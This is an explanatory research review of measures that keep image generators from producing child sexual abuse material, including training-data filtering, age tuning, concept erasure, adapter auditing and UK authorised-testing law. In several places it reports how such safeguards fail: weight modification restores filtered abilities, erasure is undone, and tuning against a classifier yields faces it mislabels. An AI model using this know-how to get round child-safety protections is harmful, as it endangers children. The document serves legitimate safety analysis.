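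Raters' disagreement about age may have made the filtered models look less safe than they were. Consider a hypothetical model that never drew a child, and whose every image showed someone with glasses and an apparent age of 21. If viewers' guesses have the 4.2-year spread that Foitos and colleagues estimated, about 24% of raters would guess an age under 18, and the average guess among those raters would be 15.5. The model would then appear to produce a child within 12 attempts. These figures are close to the results for Conceptual Captions, where the average guess for successful images was 15.0. The filtered models learned from thousands of pictures of children, so they probably drew some obvious children too. But it is impossible to tell from the averages which images showed obvious children and which showed young adults whom some raters took for minors.

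### How few pictures are few enough?

Filtering might still work if it left almost nothing to learn from. Creţu and colleagues tested the extreme case with Sprigatito, a Pokémon character that first appeared in November 2022, after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained. They prompted that model for the character by name and with 20 different descriptions, each repeated five times, and it never drew the character. This supports the claim that a model cannot draw what is absent from its training data, at least for an invented creature with a specific design. A child may be a harder case, because a model trained on images of adults of many ages might extend the pattern to younger people. It could also learn a child's proportions from a statue or a drawing, so the researchers wanted to remove those too.

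If a filter is better than those available now but still imperfect, the number of pictures it misses may matter a great deal. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) tested this with another harmless combination in *Position*, a paper from Carnegie Mellon University and Thorn. They trained small models on photographs of blond celebrities without glasses and of other celebrities with glasses, then counted how often the models drew a blond person with glasses. This happened about 0.1% of the time with 750 pictures of glasses and 1.5% of the time with 1,000. By Creţu and colleagues' measure, the number of attempts needed to get such a picture would fall from about 3,000 to about 200.

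The sharp threshold is encouraging because a filter would only have to get below it, but a threshold measured under ordinary use can be far too high for a safety guarantee. When Kale and colleagues tested what a similar model could do at its best, using black hair instead of blond, 64 pictures of glasses were enough for a success rate of about 10%, or 29 attempts. They conclude that partial cleaning may be effective but "the bar is high".

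It is also unclear whether the threshold depends on how many pictures of children remain or on their share of the data. Creţu and colleagues suspect that larger training sets make children easier to draw, because models trained on LAION-Face needed fewer attempts than those trained on Conceptual Captions. However, the filtered LAION-Face contained both more images with children and a higher share of them, so the comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

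Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of the number and the share of unsafe pictures in *No Safe Dose*, a study of unsafe content in general, not of children or CSAM. They trained a newer kind of image model on up to 8 million pictures and varied how many showed violence, nudity and other unsafe content. On a test made up mostly of prompts meant to provoke such content, 20.6% of the model's outputs were unsafe when 96,000 of 8 million training pictures were unsafe, and 26.2% when 96,000 of 1 million were. Reducing the collection from 8 million to 1 million while keeping the unsafe share at 1.2% made no significant difference. If the same holds for children, a billion-image training set would not be much harder to protect than a small one, provided that the filter detects the same share of the pictures that show them.

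The same experiment also showed a limit to filtering. When the training data contained no pictures that the main safety classifier flagged as unsafe, 16.6% of outputs were still unsafe. Removing everything that any of four classifiers flagged lowered this only to 13.6%. Friedrich and colleagues think the model composed unsafe scenes from individually safe pictures, the same problem that led Creţu and colleagues to remove children from the training data.

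### Does the protection last?

In Creţu and colleagues' tests, people who could modify a model's weights restored most or all of an ability that filtering had removed, even one that the original training data had never contained. The third claim therefore fails for open-weight models, however good the filter is. The researchers propose that restoring the ability in such models should take about as much effort as training a model from scratch, and filtering did not come close to meeting that standard.

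The finding matters because most AI-generated abuse material currently comes from openly available models, according to Kale and colleagues. A company that runs its own generator can usually stop users from changing the weights, so the relevant results for that company are those for unmodified models.

Research on language models has been more favourable to filtering. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering the training text of open-weight language models gave them more than ten times as much resistance to tampering as the best safeguards added after training. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training. The two results do not necessarily conflict. A language model may have to learn many separate facts to acquire dangerous technical knowledge, whereas an image model that can draw adults already has most of what it needs to draw a child.

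Later training can also restore an ability unintentionally. Friedrich and colleagues further trained their models on a small set of attractive pictures that four classifiers had judged safe. The share of unsafe outputs from the fully filtered model rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. That model remained safer than those first trained on data that included unsafe pictures, but the gap narrowed. A developer who filters children from the original data would therefore need to repeat the tests after every later round of training.

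### How filtering changed apparent age

Creţu and colleagues gave the filtered and unfiltered models the same prompts and the same starting noise. The paired images often had similar poses, clothes and backgrounds, but the person looked older in the filtered model's version. The average perceived age of a child with glasses rose from 7.6 to 15.0 years with Conceptual Captions and from 7.4 to 15.4 with LAION-Face. After the researchers adjusted for image quality and style, the increase was at least six years in every test of an unmodified filtered model. Some of the prompts stated an age, so filtering presumably also made apparent age match the requested age less closely.

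One reason for the shift may be that filters miss teenagers more often than small children. This can't be confirmed from the benchmark's labels, which record only whether an image contains a child, but an invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a collection has 100,000 pictures of children under 13 and 60,000 of teenagers under 18. A filter that detects 98% of the younger group and 87% of the older one leaves 2,000 pictures of children and 7,800 of teenagers. Overall, it detects 93.9%, the same as in the experiment, but the share of teenagers among the remaining minors rises from 38% to 80%. A model trained on these pictures would learn that a "child" usually looks like a teenager.

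Filtering also changed how old adults looked. For the prompt "mother", raters judged the oldest person in the picture to be 12.5 years older with the filtered Conceptual Captions model than with the unfiltered one, and 8.8 years older with LAION-Face. According to Koltermann, the unfiltered models often drew mothers with babies. After filtering, the babies disappeared and the women looked noticeably older.

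This happens because the filter removes whole pictures. Suppose a collection has 700 pictures of young mothers, 80% of which include a child, and 300 pictures of older mothers, 20% of which include one. A perfect child filter keeps 140 pictures of young mothers and 240 of older ones. The share of young mothers falls from 70% to 37%, although the filter was not meant to remove adults.

The evidence for other women is weaker. The paper's introduction says that filtering also made it harder to get young women from the prompt "woman", but its detailed results show no statistically significant change in the women's age. Their estimated age fell by about 6 years with Conceptual Captions and rose by about 3 years with LAION-Face. With only 50 images per model for each prompt, the test could miss a shift of several years.

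None of these prompts tests the default age for "a person" or "a student". Filtering removed most minors from the data, so it should reduce how many such prompts produce. The average age would probably change less than for "mother", because most models already draw few children when the prompt says only "person". The change could be larger for "student", because the data would lose most pictures of school pupils but keep those of university students, making the model more likely to draw an adult. This adult default comes from the data instead of a rule, so a developer cannot easily switch it off for a school brochure.

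Filtering out children made playgrounds much harder to draw for models trained on LAION-Face, but not significantly harder for those trained on Conceptual Captions. According to the researchers, every picture in LAION-Face contains a face, and most faces on a playground belong to children, so the filter removed nearly all the playgrounds. More than half of the pictures in Conceptual Captions contain no people, which probably left enough empty playgrounds to learn from.

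A filter with fewer false alarms solved some of these problems but created others. Mothers no longer looked significantly older with LAION-Face, but they still did with Conceptual Captions, where playgrounds also became harder to draw than with the original filter.

General quality scores mostly did not reflect these changes. Creţu and colleagues used a standard measure that compares generated pictures with real ones, and filtering made a significant difference in only two of eight comparisons. Friedrich and colleagues found no measurable loss of quality from removing unsafe pictures, but they also relied on overall scores, so they may have missed side effects on particular subjects.

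### How far the results apply to other models

The models in the experiment were small and old-fashioned compared with commercial generators. They produced images 256 pixels wide and learned from 2 million and 34 million pictures instead of billions. Creţu and colleagues expect more capable models to draw children more easily after filtering. This is plausible, but Friedrich and colleagues found almost no difference in unsafe outputs between a model with 1.2 billion parameters and one three times as large.

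The researchers trained only the part of the system that generates images. They used an existing model, CLIP, to interpret prompts, and it had been trained on unfiltered pictures and captions. This is standard practice, but it left the system with information about what words for children mean. Friedrich and colleagues offer some evidence that the text component matters. In their fully filtered model, replacing the usual text component with one designed for safety reduced unsafe outputs from 16.6% to 9.6%. A child filter might therefore work better if the developer also trained the text component on filtered data.

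Using a child with glasses as a stand-in for illegal content adds further uncertainty. The subject is ordinary and the pictures mostly showed faces, while illegal content is more complex and might be harder for a filtered model to produce. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge this but cannot test it, so their figure of 12 attempts is not a usable estimate for illegal content. Their comparison between filtered and unfiltered models is more informative than that figure.

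Each filtered result also comes from a single trained model. Training the same design again can give slightly different results, so small differences, such as 9 versus 12 attempts, are weak evidence. The differences in perceived age are much larger and appeared with both collections.

### Filtering as one of several protections

Policy recommendations present child filtering as one measure among several, and Creţu and colleagues tested it alone. On a service that also checks prompts and pictures, even a modest increase in the number of attempts can help, because each attempt gives the company another chance to notice. Suppose that the checks detect a forbidden attempt with probability *d*, and that the company then closes the account. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *r* when the checks miss it, the user's overall chance of success is

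*r*(1 − *d*) / (1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *d*))

If *d* is 50%, reducing *r* from 80% to 23% lowers the user's chance from 44% to 19%. Without any checks, *d* is zero and the chance is 100% for either value of *r*, since the user can keep trying. The reduction in *r* is therefore of some use to a company that runs its own generator, but almost none once people can run the model on their own computers.

Removing children from the training data would help less if it made the remaining pictures of minors harder to check. Age software misses more minors as they approach 18, and the minors that filtered models drew looked much closer to 18. In a hypothetical example, a generator draws 1,000 apparent minors and the output filter misses 0.5% of them, or 5. If filtering the training data cuts the number drawn to 300 but raises the miss rate to 1.5% because the minors look older, the output filter misses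 4.5, almost as many as before. A company can only find out whether this happens by testing the filtered model and the output filter together.

Friedrich and colleagues point out that developers of open-weight models cannot enforce an output filter, so changes to the training data are comparatively durable. Removing children from the data can still affect what people get from the model if they use it as released. The model's purpose determines whether that effect justifies losing ordinary pictures of children and changing pictures of mothers and playgrounds. A model for product photographs or architecture would lose little, while one for illustrating children's books would lose its main subject.

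Outsiders can't tell how companies have dealt with this trade-off. Creţu told Koltermann that many companies publicly support the child-safety recommendations without saying which measures they have adopted or how well they work. She wants companies to publish the results of their safety tests, including side effects. For child filtering, a useful report would give the filter's detection rate by apparent age, the estimated number of images showing children that remain in the data, and the apparent ages of the people the finished model generates for a few ordinary prompts.

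## Other ways to constrain age in training

Removing children from the training data also removes many ordinary pictures. Developers can instead remove sexual content, tune a trained model towards older faces, or edit its weights so that it no longer draws children, which is called concept erasure. Removing sexual content looks like the best choice for a generator that has to draw children, because mistakes about age then do much less harm. Tuning reduces the share of apparent minors, but not to zero, and people can often undo concept erasure. All of these measures are hard to check because developers mostly can't lawfully try to generate the prohibited images.

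### Composition and the choice of what to remove

Image models can combine things they learned separately, such as an astronaut and a horse. Researchers call this ability composition. If a developer removes only existing abuse images from the training data, children and sexual content both remain, and the model may combine them. Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) warns of this risk, and Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* acknowledges it.

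| What the developer removes | What stays in the data | What the model could still combine | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only CSAM | Children and adult sexual content | Both parts | Very little |
| All sexual content | Children and other pictures of adults | Children with whatever sexual content the filter missed | Lawful adult content |
| All children | Adults, including sexual content | Sexual content with whatever children the filter missed | Ordinary pictures of children |
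| All people | Objects, animals and scenery | Only what the filter missed | Every picture of a person |

Nichol and colleagues trained a version of GLIDE, an early text-to-image model from OpenAI, on data without people, and afterwards they could not get it to draw anyone. Creţu and colleagues take this as a sign that removing people is enough to prevent misuse through prompts. But such a model also can't make harmless images of people of any age, such as a student at a desk.

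Stability AI removed less from the data for Stable Diffusion 2, leaving out only images that software had scored as very likely to be sexual. Researchers later found that the models could still produce explicit pictures. Creţu and colleagues say developers have chosen such filters by rule of thumb, without defining what the filters had to achieve, which makes the failures hard to explain. One likely cause is that the filters missed some images. Another is that models can combine concepts learned from separate images, since Friedrich and colleagues still got unsafe outputs after removing everything that any of four classifiers had flagged.

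Removing sexual content from the training data is particularly useful when a prompt doesn't specify age. The model's default ages should stay much the same, so "a student" could still be fourteen or twenty. But if the model can't draw sexual content, a mistake about the student's age won't result in a prohibited sexual image. Deciding what counts as sexual is difficult, because a strict filter could also remove paintings of nudes and medical pictures.

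Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommend that developers of open models separate images of children from adult sexual content in their training data and choose which to keep. For tools that make people in a picture look younger, they recommend training data with no adult sexual content at all. They also warn that removing too much data can weaken a model in unrelated areas, and that automated filters may be better at finding abuse images of light-skinned children than of dark-skinned children. OpenAI's CSAM classifier later showed a similar gap.

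### What developers say they do

Nine companies, including Microsoft and Stability AI, committed to these principles in April 2024 (Thorn, 2024). Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), a review of the first year, reports that leading companies had filtered multiple training sets for CSAM and other abusive material. It adds that more companies need a way to deal with composition. It also found that ordinary filters for adult content can miss signs specific to abuse images. Thorn did not verify the data, which the companies supplied.

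Runway, which makes video generators, has described a broader policy. McDowell (2026) writes in *Our Approach to Child Safety* that the company uses digital fingerprints of known images, child-safety classifiers and language models to keep sexual content out of its training data, whether it involves minors or adults. If the filters work well, Runway has removed the sexual content that a model would need to combine with depictions of minors to generate sexual images of them. McDowell doesn't say how much sexual content the filters miss, so outsiders can't judge how complete the removal is.

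### Tuning a model towards a chosen spread of ages

A developer can also change how often a trained model depicts each age without changing the training data. Shen, Du and colleagues (2023) did this with Stable Diffusion 1.5 in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*. They aimed for 25% of the people in each occupation to look old and 75% to look young, while also balancing gender and race.

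Their program generates a batch of pictures from one prompt, and a classifier estimates the probability that each face is old. The program then draws "old" and "young" labels at random in the target proportions and assigns them to the pictures in the way that requires the least change overall. Averaging over many draws gives each picture a most likely label and a degree of confidence in it. Training tries to reduce the loss, a number that is high when the classifier disagrees with these labels and that leaves out pictures whose labels have low confidence.

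Suppose a batch has four faces, and the classifier gives them probabilities of 5%, 10%, 30% and 40% of being old. Each of the four random labels has a 25% chance of being "old", so at least one is "old" in 68% of draws. Whenever that happens, the fourth face gets an "old" label, because it needs the least change. Its target is therefore "old" with 68% confidence, and training pushes it to look older. The third face gets an "old" label only if at least two labels are "old", which happens in 26% of draws, so its target remains "young".

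Two further penalties limit side effects by keeping each picture similar to what the original model generated from the same noise and keeping the faces realistic. Shen and colleagues also changed how the program traces errors back through the denoising steps, because the standard calculation made the corrections so large and erratic that the model learned nothing in a test run of 1,000 rounds. They solved this by ignoring the links between steps.

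The next table gives the share of people who looked old, according to a separately trained classifier.

| Model | Average share looking old | Standard deviation across occupations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 20.2% | 26.3 points |
| Tuned for gender and race only | 14.7% | 21.6 points |
| Tuned for gender, race and age | 24.8% | 9.1 points |

The average almost exactly matched the target. Individual occupations varied much less than before, though some were still far from the target. The middle row shows that tuning only for gender and race can unintentionally make the generated people younger.

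This result does not measure how often the model depicts minors. Shen and colleagues counted everyone under about 39 as young, so a model whose young people were all ten years old would have scored just as well. The method could use narrower age groups if the classifier could distinguish them. The age data came from FairFace, which puts ages 10 to 19 in one band. A developer using those bands would have to exclude 18- and 19-year-olds along with the minors, creating a small age buffer.

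Tuning a model against a classifier can also teach it to produce images that the classifier mislabels. When Shen and colleagues tuned the network that draws the picture, the classifier labeled some faces as one gender while people saw the other. If the same thing happened with age, a model could learn to draw teenagers that the classifier labels as adults, and an output filter built on similar software would miss them. Shen and colleagues recommend tuning the part of the model that interprets the prompt instead.

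Some newer methods steer the image during generation without changing the model's weights. *Inference-Time Attribute Distribution Alignment for Unconditional Diffusion* (2026) does this for generators that take no prompt, and it cites FairGen (2025), a method that guides sensitive attributes during generation. A company can adjust this kind of control without retraining the model, for example to allow children in a school brochure. The control offers little protection in an open-weight model, because whoever runs the model can leave it out.

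### Why a better average is not a guarantee

A model can meet its target for average apparent age and still draw some people who look like minors. The next table assumes that the apparent ages an invented model draws for "a person" follow a bell curve.

| Average apparent age | Standard deviation | Share under 18 | Apparent minors per million pictures |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 27 | 6 years | 6.7% | 67,000 |
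| 33 | 6 years | 0.6% | 6,200 |
| 33 | 8 years | 3.0% | 30,000 |
| 39 | 6 years | 0.02% | 230 |

Raising the average age from 27 to 33 removes about 90% of the apparent minors. If the developer also widens the range of ages, as fairness tuning often aims to do, about 40% of that reduction is lost. Even with an average age of 39, a service that makes millions of pictures a day would produce hundreds of apparent minors that nobody requested.

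Real models may have more extreme results than a bell curve predicts, because the scene affects the age. A model could draw no minors for "a doctor" and many for "a pupil", and the average would not show the difference. Rare cases also seldom appear during tuning. If 0.6% of pictures show an apparent minor, a batch of 24 will contain none about 86% of the time, and the program then has nothing to correct.

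A developer could target the rare cases by penalising every face that looks younger than 25, regardless of the average. That would probably reduce their number further, but the penalty would only apply to faces that the age estimator classifies as young. It would also make children difficult to generate on request, unless the developer switched the penalty off for prompts that ask for a child.

### Concept erasure

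Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, describe the general aim of concept erasure as moving a trained model's weights towards what they would have been if the model had never seen the concept. One common method reverses the guidance formula from the first section. For the unwanted word, the developer trains the model to output

new prediction = *u* − *s*(*c* − *u*)

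As before, *u* and *c* are the original model's predictions without and with the word. The minus sign moves the picture away from the word. If the word is "church", the edited model draws a scene without one. The developer needs only the word and the original model, with no new pictures.

Civitai, a platform where people share image models, announced a version of concept erasure in 2024 that replaces chosen concepts in existing models, and said it did not reduce quality. Suriyakumar and colleagues report that Civitai uses concept erasure to prevent CSAM in its own online generator. Erasure there doesn't protect against harmful models that people upload, which Civitai still has to discover through reports.

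A child is harder to erase than a church, because a picture either contains a church or it doesn't, whereas age is continuous. A face of 17 shares nearly everything with a face of 19, so an edit that affects one will affect the other. Suppose that an edit blocks half of all faces at some boundary age, and that its effect fades gradually on either side:

share blocked = 1 / (1 + *e*^((age − boundary) / 2))

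In an invented example, setting the edit's boundary at 18 blocks 98% of ten-year-olds but only 62% of 17-year-olds, and it also blocks 12% of 22-year-olds. Moving the boundary to 26 blocks 99% of 17-year-olds, but also 88% of 22-year-olds and 12% of 30-year-olds. Any gradual edit involves the same tradeoff. Raising the boundary is like adding an age buffer to a filter, except that the company can't lift it for a harmless picture.

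A model may also draw children when the prompt doesn't contain the word "child", as with a family at breakfast or a school play. Editing how the model responds to that word might not change those pictures. A broader edit would change more of them but would probably cause side effects like those of child filtering, which made women look older in pictures of mothers.

Shen and colleagues' comparison of methods for reducing gender bias shows the trade-off between reducing bias and preserving a model's pictures. They scored bias from 0 (an even split) to 1 (everyone the same gender). Unified Concept Editing, which edits weights directly, lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.59. Their own fine-tuning lowered it to 0.23 but changed the pictures more. Light edits may preserve a model's pictures partly because they leave the people in them unchanged. To measure this for age, a developer could request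 ordinary portraits of people aged 10 to 40 before and after an edit and have viewers judge how old the people look.

Concept erasure's other weakness is durability. Suriyakumar and colleagues cite numerous studies in which it failed as a safeguard for open-weight models. In *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, Kale, Portnoff and colleagues add that existing methods offer only probabilistic guarantees. They argue that if a developer discovers abuse images in the training data, those images must have no effect on what the model produces. Only retraining from scratch reliably achieves this, and it is extremely expensive.

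Kale and colleagues also discuss two more ambitious ideas. One is a model that can draw children and adult content but can't combine them, perhaps because it keeps sensitive material in a separate store that the developer can disconnect. Software would first have to sort that material reliably, and the quality of ordinary pictures might suffer. The other is a model that stops working properly if someone trains it on harmful content. Building one usually requires training it on the task it should resist, and developers can't legally obtain the material needed for that.

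### Auditing without generating images

Developers usually test whether filtering, tuning or editing a model has worked by requesting the unwanted content and counting how often the model produces it. Suriyakumar and colleagues say that attempting to generate CSAM is unlawful in the United States and several other places, whatever the tester's intention. US courts have treated some wholly synthetic images differently, as described earlier, but a tester can't know in advance how a court would treat an output.

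Thorn's guidance suggests testing separately whether a model can generate realistic children and whether it can generate adult sexual content. A model that does both well and is good at composition can probably combine them. The test is useful for a model that should lack one of these abilities, but less useful for one that has both and relies on some other safeguard, because it doesn't measure how well that safeguard works.

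In July 2026, MIT publicised a method for examining adapters without generating any images. Adapters are small add-on files that people use to specialise an open-weight model. Platforms want to identify harmful ones before anyone downloads them. An adapter stores its changes to the model as the product of two thin grids of numbers. For a 1,000 by 1,000 grid of weights, a typical adapter needs 32,000 numbers instead of a million, so it takes little computing power to train and is easy to share.

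Suriyakumar and colleagues call their method Gaussian probing. They attach the adapter to its base model and feed in random noise without a prompt. As the model removes the noise, they record the activity in its inner layers at several steps, stopping before the decoder produces an image. They average over up to 1,024 such runs to get a numerical profile of what the adapter changes, then train a simple classifier to distinguish the profiles of harmful adapters from those of harmless ones.

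Authorised organisations held the harmful adapters throughout, and the researchers neither possessed nor generated abuse images. The table shows results for three base models. The fourth column gives the highest true miss rate consistent, at 95% confidence, with finding no misses in a test of that size.

| Base model | Harmful adapters | Detected | Miss rate could be as high as | Ordinary adapters wrongly flagged |
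|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 18 | 15% | under 1% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 34 | 34 | 8% | under 1% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 74 | 4% | 4.2% |

The WebWire press release *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content* describes this as 100 percent accuracy. That figure is only the detection rate in a small test, and Suriyakumar and colleagues warn against expecting near-perfect detection in use. The method also flagged a few percent of the adult-content adapters. These are not all clear mistakes, because some of the adapters may have been trained on abuse images.

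False alarms could be a problem on a large platform. If people upload 200,000 adapters and one in 1,000 is harmful, a false alarm rate of 1% produces about 2,000 wrong flags alongside 200 correct ones. Reviewers can't settle a doubtful case by running the adapter, since that might create prohibited images. A platform could decline to host every flagged file, but this would block some hobbyists' harmless uploads.

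Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, propose a cheaper test that doesn't run the model at all. The researchers, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reasoned that an adapter has to recognise a cue in its input and then add something to the picture. In the simplest case,

change in weights = strength × (what the adapter adds) × (the cue it responds to)

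The researchers use a standard calculation to separate the direction of what the adapter adds from its strength. They keep only the direction, which stays the same if someone changes the strength, and give the directions from each relevant layer to a simple classifier.

They used ordinary age as a legal stand-in for harmful content, training 300 adapters on synthetic faces of children, youths and adults. The classifier distinguished the groups with a score of 0.993, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored about 0.5 when the researchers shuffled the labels, and it could not identify which training settings they had used. This is good evidence that the apparent age of the people in the training pictures has a clear, detectable effect on an adapter. However, the age groups were broad, and the researchers didn't test the method on harmful adapters. The method would also detect children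 in the training data of an adapter made for illustrating children's books, so a platform would need evidence of sexual content as well.

Platforms can't rely on uploaders' descriptions for this. Africa and colleagues examined 63,288 adapters from a large platform and found that only 21% came with detailed training records. Uploaders can also write whatever they like in a description.

Neither method can yet verify the measures described above, because both detect whether someone specialised an adapter in a certain direction, whereas filtering, tuning and erasure change the base model. Suriyakumar and colleagues leave open whether a similar test could work on a base model alone. Their work also does not cover harmful abilities that arise when people combine several harmless adapters.

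### Authorised testing in the United Kingdom

In November 2025 the British government announced an amendment that would let authorised testers check models directly before release, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. The government's press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, says that ministers would be able to authorise AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation. The bill became law on 29 April 2026, as Tang (2026) notes in *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders*.

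The same Act creates an offence covering AI image generators for child sexual abuse material, so testers who hold such a model also need protection. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* explains that the Secretary of State can permit relevant organisations to possess these generators for purposes such as testing their capabilities. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records that ministers can amend the list of offences to which the defence applies, and that the Scottish government and Northern Ireland's justice department wanted it to extend to their jurisdictions.

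British permission presumably wouldn't protect a company's staff in the United States, so an international developer might have to run such tests in Britain or through a British organisation. Thorn's 2025 review calls for partnerships between companies and public bodies to make lawful testing more widely possible.

### How much cleaning is enough

Even lawful tests can't show that a model is unable to produce something, because nobody can try every prompt with every pattern of noise. Creţu and colleagues therefore propose a standard based on time:

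time to modify the model + time per picture × number of attempts ≥ a chosen minimum

A standard could require that someone would need at least 20 years of attempts for a 95% chance of success. If each picture takes five seconds and nobody can modify the model, this allows at most one success in about 42 million attempts. To confirm this rate, a tester would need to generate about 126 million pictures without a single success. A thousand machines could do this in a week, but the result would cover only one way of prompting, and software would have to judge every picture correctly.

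Kale and colleagues list partial data cleaning as an open problem because nobody can yet use the number of images a filter misses to calculate how likely a model is to produce the prohibited content. The experiments with pictures of glasses did not establish a safe limit. Kale and colleagues want formal guarantees that would let a developer work out before training how clean the data has to be.
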